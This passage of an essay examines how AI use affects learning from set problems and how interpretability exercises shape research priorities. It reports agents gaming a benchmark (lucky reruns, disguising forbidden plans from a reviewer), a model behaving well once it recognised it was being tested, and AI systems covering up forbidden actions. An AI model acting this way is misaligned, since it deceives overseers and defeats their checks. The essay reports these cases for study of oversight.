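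Two studies cover ordinary use over longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the closer of the two to puzzle practice, follows competitive programmers. According to Fan's summary, heavy reliance on AI during practice was associated with smaller skill gains among people who used it as a substitute for their own work, but not among those who used it to complement that work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a mathematics platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and their results fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. Neither study assigned people at random, so other differences between users or periods could explain part of these results.

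### How setters have responded

Scores from unsupervised tests have also become harder for selectors to trust. In MATS's test of research taste, the 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2 points, while applicants who earned the top grade averaged 64.4. Research streams ranked only 3 of the 24, so flagging mostly worked, but applicants who misused AI undetected probably received a top grade.

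Telling people not to use AI doesn't reliably stop them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could record screens. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* also relies on a rule, telling applicants to complete take-home tests without Claude unless the company says otherwise.

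Anthropic has had to change its hiring tests as well. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes one in which candidates speed up a program for a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people have taken it since early 2024. According to documentation on Mintlify, candidates first had four hours and a program that took 147,734 steps. When Claude Opus 4 began to beat most of them, Anthropic cut the time to two hours and provided a program that was already eight times faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best candidates within the two hours.

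The next version has odd constraints inspired by a series of programming puzzle games, and candidates have to build their own debugging tools. *Anthropic Publishes AI-Resistant Technical Evaluations* (2026) says that candidates may use AI on it. The idea is that people still have an advantage on problems unlike anything in a model's training data. Hume described this version in January 2026, and models have improved a lot since then, so it may already need replacing. Teachers could copy the approach, but if they have to make an exercise stranger with every new model, it may also become less like research.

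The Alignment Research Center, by contrast, encouraged AI use in its White-Box contest. It wanted to learn how far AI could get on a research problem with a clear score, and was unsure whether entries written mostly by AI would yield any general insight. It suggested that understanding the code might help contestants win the prize for ideas. A place on the main leaderboard shows what a person and an AI system achieved together, which may be what an employer wants to know, but it is weak evidence of what the person learned.

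### Solving by hand or supervising AI

One view is that people should still solve exercises by hand because somebody has to check what AI researchers produce. Anthropic's summary of the Trio study supports this view, suggesting that "getting painfully stuck" is probably important for mastery. Checking is certainly needed, since 39 of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed involved cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Someone who has run noisy experiments is likely to understand why a lucky rerun proves nothing, but in this project an AI monitor caught the cheating.

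Others would have people practise directing and checking AI researchers, since this is increasingly the job. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Their agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. Starting from a human idea made no difference to their results, but the choice of benchmarks did. This suggests that human effort is more useful in choosing benchmarks, a choice that the setter of a puzzle makes for the solver.

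Each view depends on an untested assumption. The Trio quiz showed that people who worked without AI understood the library better, but nobody then asked them to find the faults in an AI system's research. People who practise supervising AI will improve only if they find out when they were wrong to trust it, which requires examples with known faults. Setters could make these the way they make auditing games, by planting errors in reports written by AI.

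An experiment could compare the two directly. The organisers would randomly divide newcomers with similar training into two groups and give each 60 hours of practice. One group would explain small networks by hand. The other would have AI agents explain the same networks, then look for mistakes, including planted ones, in the explanations. Both groups would see the correct answers afterwards. The organisers would need to record the first group's screens, given what happened in the Trio pilots.

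Everyone would then judge the same 20 reports by AI researchers on unfamiliar problems, ten of them with a serious flaw, using whatever AI tools they liked. Each person's score would be

share of flawed reports caught − share of sound reports rejected.

Someone who rejected seven of the ten flawed reports and two of the ten sound ones would score 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Rejecting every report would score zero.

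If solving by hand builds judgement, the first group should do better, even though only the second has practised this kind of task. If the second group does better, it may just be more familiar with the format, so some of the flaws should be of a kind that neither group has seen. An AI system should also judge the reports on its own. If it did as well as both groups, neither kind of practice would add much to checking such reports, and learners might do better to practise choosing problems and benchmarks.

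The experiment would need about 63 people per group, or more than four ARENA cohorts in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With more people, the organisers could also vary whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the learner's own attempt, as Fan proposes. That would help teachers who have already decided to allow AI choose what it should be allowed to do.

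## How set problems shape what researchers choose to study

Choosing problems is hard to practise because it can take months to find out whether a choice was good, so someone who tests ideas only by carrying them out gets a few results a year. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, who came up with the idea behind auditing games, suggested exercises that use faster but less reliable tests. Olah defines research taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems.

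In one exercise, a learner lists research ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings that still seem wrong after some thought. In another, the learner watches for papers that test the same ideas and compares the results with what the learner had expected. Researchers who brainstorm have tens or hundreds of ideas for every one they try, so other people's papers can provide a lot of feedback on ideas they haven't tried themselves.

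Even a poor test can be worth using if it is cheap. Suppose half of a learner's ideas are good, and a mentor judges 70% of them correctly. If carrying out an idea always settles the matter, three finished projects provide three bits of information. With H as defined earlier for puzzle results, each of the mentor's verdicts provides

1 − H(0.7) ≈ 0.12 bits,

so 50 verdicts provide about six. But this assumes that the mentor's mistakes are independent. A mentor who undervalues a whole kind of research will make the same mistake many times, and the learner may adopt it. Olah therefore also recommends asking where one's own research community has been wrong, and making the best case for communities with different taste.

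Olah thought doing things like this had helped, and had occasionally helped people Olah mentored, but called the advice a rough note. One researcher replied that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

Nanda (2025) defines taste more broadly, as what guides every research decision that has no obvious right answer, including which odd results to pursue and which experiments will be conclusive. Researchers learn within minutes or days whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months or years to learn whether the project was worth doing. Nanda therefore expects people to develop taste in experiments long before taste in projects. To develop taste faster, he suggests predicting a mentor's answer before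 asking a question and, if the prediction is wrong, working out why.

Puzzles about small networks give plenty of practice at the quicker decisions. For example, the solver who noticed that the sorting network often attended to the "wrong" number had to decide whether this was a detail or a flaw in the explanation. Puzzles give much less practice at abandoning a project, and none at choosing one. Nanda has observed that people usually become confident in their research intuitions well before those intuitions are reliable, and that seeing some of their exciting ideas fail helps a lot. Solvers can learn from a puzzle that their hypothesis was wrong, but not whether they choose good questions, because the question was chosen for them.

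Real projects also seem to improve taste slowly. MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort to rate themselves out of ten before and after the programme. Their ratings rose by 1.35 points for research taste, 1.53 for technical skill and 1.93 for knowledge of the field. This order fits Nanda's account, but the differences are small and self-ratings can be unreliable.

### What solvable puzzles suggest about networks

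If most newcomers learn from the same kinds of problem, the setters' choices can affect a whole field. Casper created his challenges in response to researchers' habit of picking convenient problems. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there. He feared that it would produce methods that could not keep pace with AI.

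Casper also worried that these choices gave people a false picture of neural networks. A well-known analysis had found that a small network did modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with a neat trigonometric method. Successes like this suggest that networks generally contain tidy programs. Casper believed that his second challenge network instead filled in the gaps between examples it had seen. If most networks do the same, people trained on the tidy cases will look for the wrong thing.

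Some invented figures show how strong this bias could be. Imagine that 10% of small networks contain a neat algorithm, and that researchers can explain 90% of those but only 10% of the others. If they publish only the networks they can explain, the share of published networks with a neat algorithm is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Newcomers who learned from these examples would think neat algorithms were five times as common as they are. Problem setters can reduce this bias by publishing networks before they know whether anyone can explain them, as Acelas did with the harder capture-the-flag challenges.

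A reader of Casper's post defended toy problems, arguing that more people can work on them, that each attempt takes few resources, and that they let researchers work on one part of a difficulty at a time. The reader thought they were especially useful for new methods that don't yet work well enough to justify a large investment, since researchers could discard the ones that failed on larger models. Casper replied that toy problems, convenient choices and methods that do not scale had helped make the field relatively unproductive.

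They disagree mainly about what happens after the toy problem. The reader's defence holds only if researchers go on to test their methods on larger models and drop the ones that fail. A puzzle series doesn't include that step, because it ends when someone explains the network.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made nearly the opposite complaint when it released AlgZoo, a collection of small networks. It argued that researchers who hope to understand networks completely had put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC considers understanding these small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. It suspects that researchers neglected them partly because they had not agreed on what counts as a full explanation.

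Casper and ARC criticise different things. Casper objects to choosing tasks because existing tools can solve them, whereas ARC published a network it had been unable to fully understand, along with a strict test of success. A small network chosen this way can expose a method's limits as well as a large one can, and takes far fewer resources to study. But ARC's argument matters only to people who think full understanding is a realistic goal.

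### Why easy problems attract more people

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, accused the whole field of the streetlight effect. His main explanation is that this can happen even if nobody chooses badly. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem with the diamond and the camera, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He produces some small results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him.

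If 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and each year 20% of the first group and 80% of the second continue, then after two years

50 × 0.2² = 2 people remain on the hard problem

50 × 0.8² = 32 people remain on the easy one.

The easy problem now has 94% of the researchers, although nobody has shown that it matters more. Wentworth acknowledges that under this model the easy problems could also be the right ones, but he argues that their popularity is no evidence either way.

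Set problems with quick answers could strengthen this effect, because they give newcomers early results. A prize can weaken it, because money and recognition for a good attempt could keep people working on a hard problem for longer, at least while an organiser is willing to read the attempts. ARC's 2022 contest was about the same problem that Alice abandons, and it paid for 56 proposals although none solved it.

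Wentworth's second explanation is that people turn to easier problems when they see no way forward. A third newcomer, Carol, realises that tampering with the sensors could make some failures undetectable. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, has no idea where to begin, and returns to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, for example that the simpler version is still useful progress. Wentworth compares this to the doubtful assumptions that players adopted in Arnold's *Baba Is You* exercise.

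He mainly blames recruitment. He thinks the hard problems require roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist, but that the field recruits mostly through university clubs full of ordinary science undergraduates. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, better exercises would do little to help solve these problems.

One reviewer called much of what Wentworth describes sensible prioritisation, since it is reasonable to work where progress is possible. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. MATS reported that 58% of its winter 2023–24 cohort had or were studying for a postgraduate degree, and nearly half of those were at doctoral level. This doesn't suggest a field staffed by undergraduates, though a degree is only a rough guide to whether someone could make progress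 on the hardest problems.

Another critic compared Wentworth to the language researchers who dismissed neural networks because they seemed to learn only the surface of language. The networks kept improving. The comparison shows that work on tractable problems can lead to important progress, but those researchers could see that each new system was better, whereas Wentworth is worried about failures that people may not be able to see.

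### Problems that leaders can understand

A problem can also attract effort because decision-makers understand it. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would probably not release an AI system until it was solved. Illegible problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may release a system before they are solved.

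Dai argues that solving a legible problem removes a reason for delay, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Work on legible problems may therefore do little good or even cause harm. Dai also considers explaining an illegible problem to the people in charge almost as good as solving it.

Dai's distinction is separate from how easy a problem is to check. ARC's question about a network with 432 weights has a precise answer, but few executives would delay a product over it. A chief executive can easily understand why a hidden goal is dangerous, but an auditor may struggle to find one. But Dai expects problems that leaders overlook to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and people can't set exercises on problems they haven't noticed.

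Several readers doubted that leaders would wait for solutions even to obvious problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders don't wait, solving legible problems doesn't make them proceed any sooner. The same reader worried that legible problems might be the important ones, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers into fruitless speculation. When the reader asked for examples, Dai pointed to unsolved questions in philosophy. The reader thought most of these could be left until later, provided people could still correct the AI system.

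Dai also mentions a reply, based on an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may need to solve a legible problem, such as aligning today's models, to gain the knowledge and skills for a less legible one. This resembles the usual case for exercises and has the same weakness, since it depends on people eventually moving on to the harder problem.

### Half the talks in one cohort

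If set problems influence careers, they should affect which topics trainees choose. At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, 52% of the fellows' talks were about interpretability, and 37% were about mechanistic interpretability in particular. Nanda's list of open problems had come out a year earlier, and McDougall's monthly puzzles were in their final months, so both came early enough to have influenced the fellows' choices.

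But the way MATS forms a cohort offers a simpler explanation. MATS chooses mentors first, and the mentors then select fellows to suit their research. The mentors that winter included Nanda, Sharkey and Casper. A programme that picks several interpretability mentors will get many interpretability talks, whether or not its applicants have seen any puzzles.

Exercises did help decide who got those places. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. The people he picked then took a month-long online course, which ended in a short research project that helped him choose whom to keep. But all of them had already applied to work with an interpretability researcher, so the exercises may not have drawn anyone to the topic.

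MATS knew that its choices could shape the field. It had about 60 fellows when it estimated that AI safety had around 500 technical researchers. It decided that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and planned to shift its next cohort towards evaluations, control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI system can do) and scalable oversight (supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors). A later fall in interpretability's share would partly reflect this decision, so it would not by itself show that newcomers had lost interest.

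### The turn towards practical aims

Some of the people who had made reverse-engineering popular later moved away from it. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but that Nanda now thought its most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In December 2025 Nanda and seven colleagues, including McDougall, who had set the monthly puzzles, published Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It explained that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now looked for problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe.

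Nanda opened a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with a case from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in its activations linked to being tested, subtracted it, and saw misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which had taken up an enormous amount of research effort.

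Google DeepMind's team is critical of its own work on sparse autoencoders, to which it devoted much of 2024. For months it measured how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activations with few dictionary entries. The scores improved, but the team could not tell what a better score meant for safety. It learned more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on them to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Casper's criticism fits well here, since the team had been working to improve a score mainly because it was measurable.

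The team now wants every project to have a "proxy task", an objective test related to a larger goal. One of its main examples is Anthropic's auditing game, in which researchers had to find a model's hidden goal. This is the clearest case of a set exercise influencing research priorities, because a leading team recommends it as a way to measure progress. But the team also warns against optimising too hard for such a task. For example, a lie detector that works only when a model writes that it is about to lie would do well on an easy test but miss real deception.

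The team no longer considers toy models, small language models or artificially flawed models good places for open-ended exploration, because their quirks may not carry over to advanced systems. It will still consider such projects if they have a convincing purpose and test. It also believes that interpretability researchers' skills, such as designing careful experiments and working with activations, transfer well to other safety problems. This is encouraging for people who learned those skills on small networks, but these are experienced researchers judging themselves and their colleagues.

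Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to fully understand how networks work, but over the past year had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. These reasons come from changes in the models and in the company's needs, and have little to do with exercises.

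### Which came first

| Date | Exercises | Research priorities |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Nanda's list of open problems | |
| July 2023 to January 2024 | McDougall's monthly puzzles | |
| Winter 2023–24 | | Interpretability makes up 52% of MATS talks |
| 2025 | Anthropic's first auditing game | |
| December 2025 | | Google DeepMind's team announces its practical turn |
| January 2026 | AlgZoo | |
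| April 2026 | Bau Lab revives the monthly puzzles | |
| May–June 2026 | ARENA's expanded course | |
| December 2026 | | Anthropic's team announces a similar turn |

People also write more exercises on topics that are already popular. When Casper wrote about the challenges in 2023, mechanistic interpretability had been fairly prominent in AI safety for about six years, and there was a new surge of interest in it. Such a surge brings in more people who can set puzzles and more who might solve them. The puzzles and the MATS talks could both have come from that surge, even if neither affected the other.

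In 2026, research priorities influenced at least some exercises. The Alignment Research Center presented AlgZoo as a contribution to the recent debate over practical and ambitious approaches. Bau Lab's puzzles, by contrast, returned four months after Google DeepMind announced its move away from similar research. They still asked solvers to reverse-engineer small networks, so the format evidently remained attractive.

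ARENA changed its course more directly. The version it taught in May and June 2026 had a new chapter on alignment science, written by McDougall, and new exercises on control. The interpretability week now included linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Both are closer to monitoring a model than to explaining it completely. ARENA says it updates its material regularly because techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months. Because McDougall also works at Google DeepMind, new priorities can reach students quickly.

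One participant asked whether the course should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities. Yet 9 of 26 people chose the interpretability week as their favourite, more than any other part, while only one chose evaluations. The evaluation exercises gave slower feedback, and participants found them less polished. If people choose a specialty partly because they enjoyed learning it, well-made exercises with quick feedback could draw them towards interpretability even when employers want something else. But the subject itself may also be more appealing.

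By the end of the course, 18 of the 26 participants reported that their career goals had changed at least a little, and four described the change as significant. Conversations with researchers in the office could easily have mattered more than the exercises. ARENA could separate the two effects by asking each participant, before and after the course, which topic they planned to work on, and then asking what had changed their mind.
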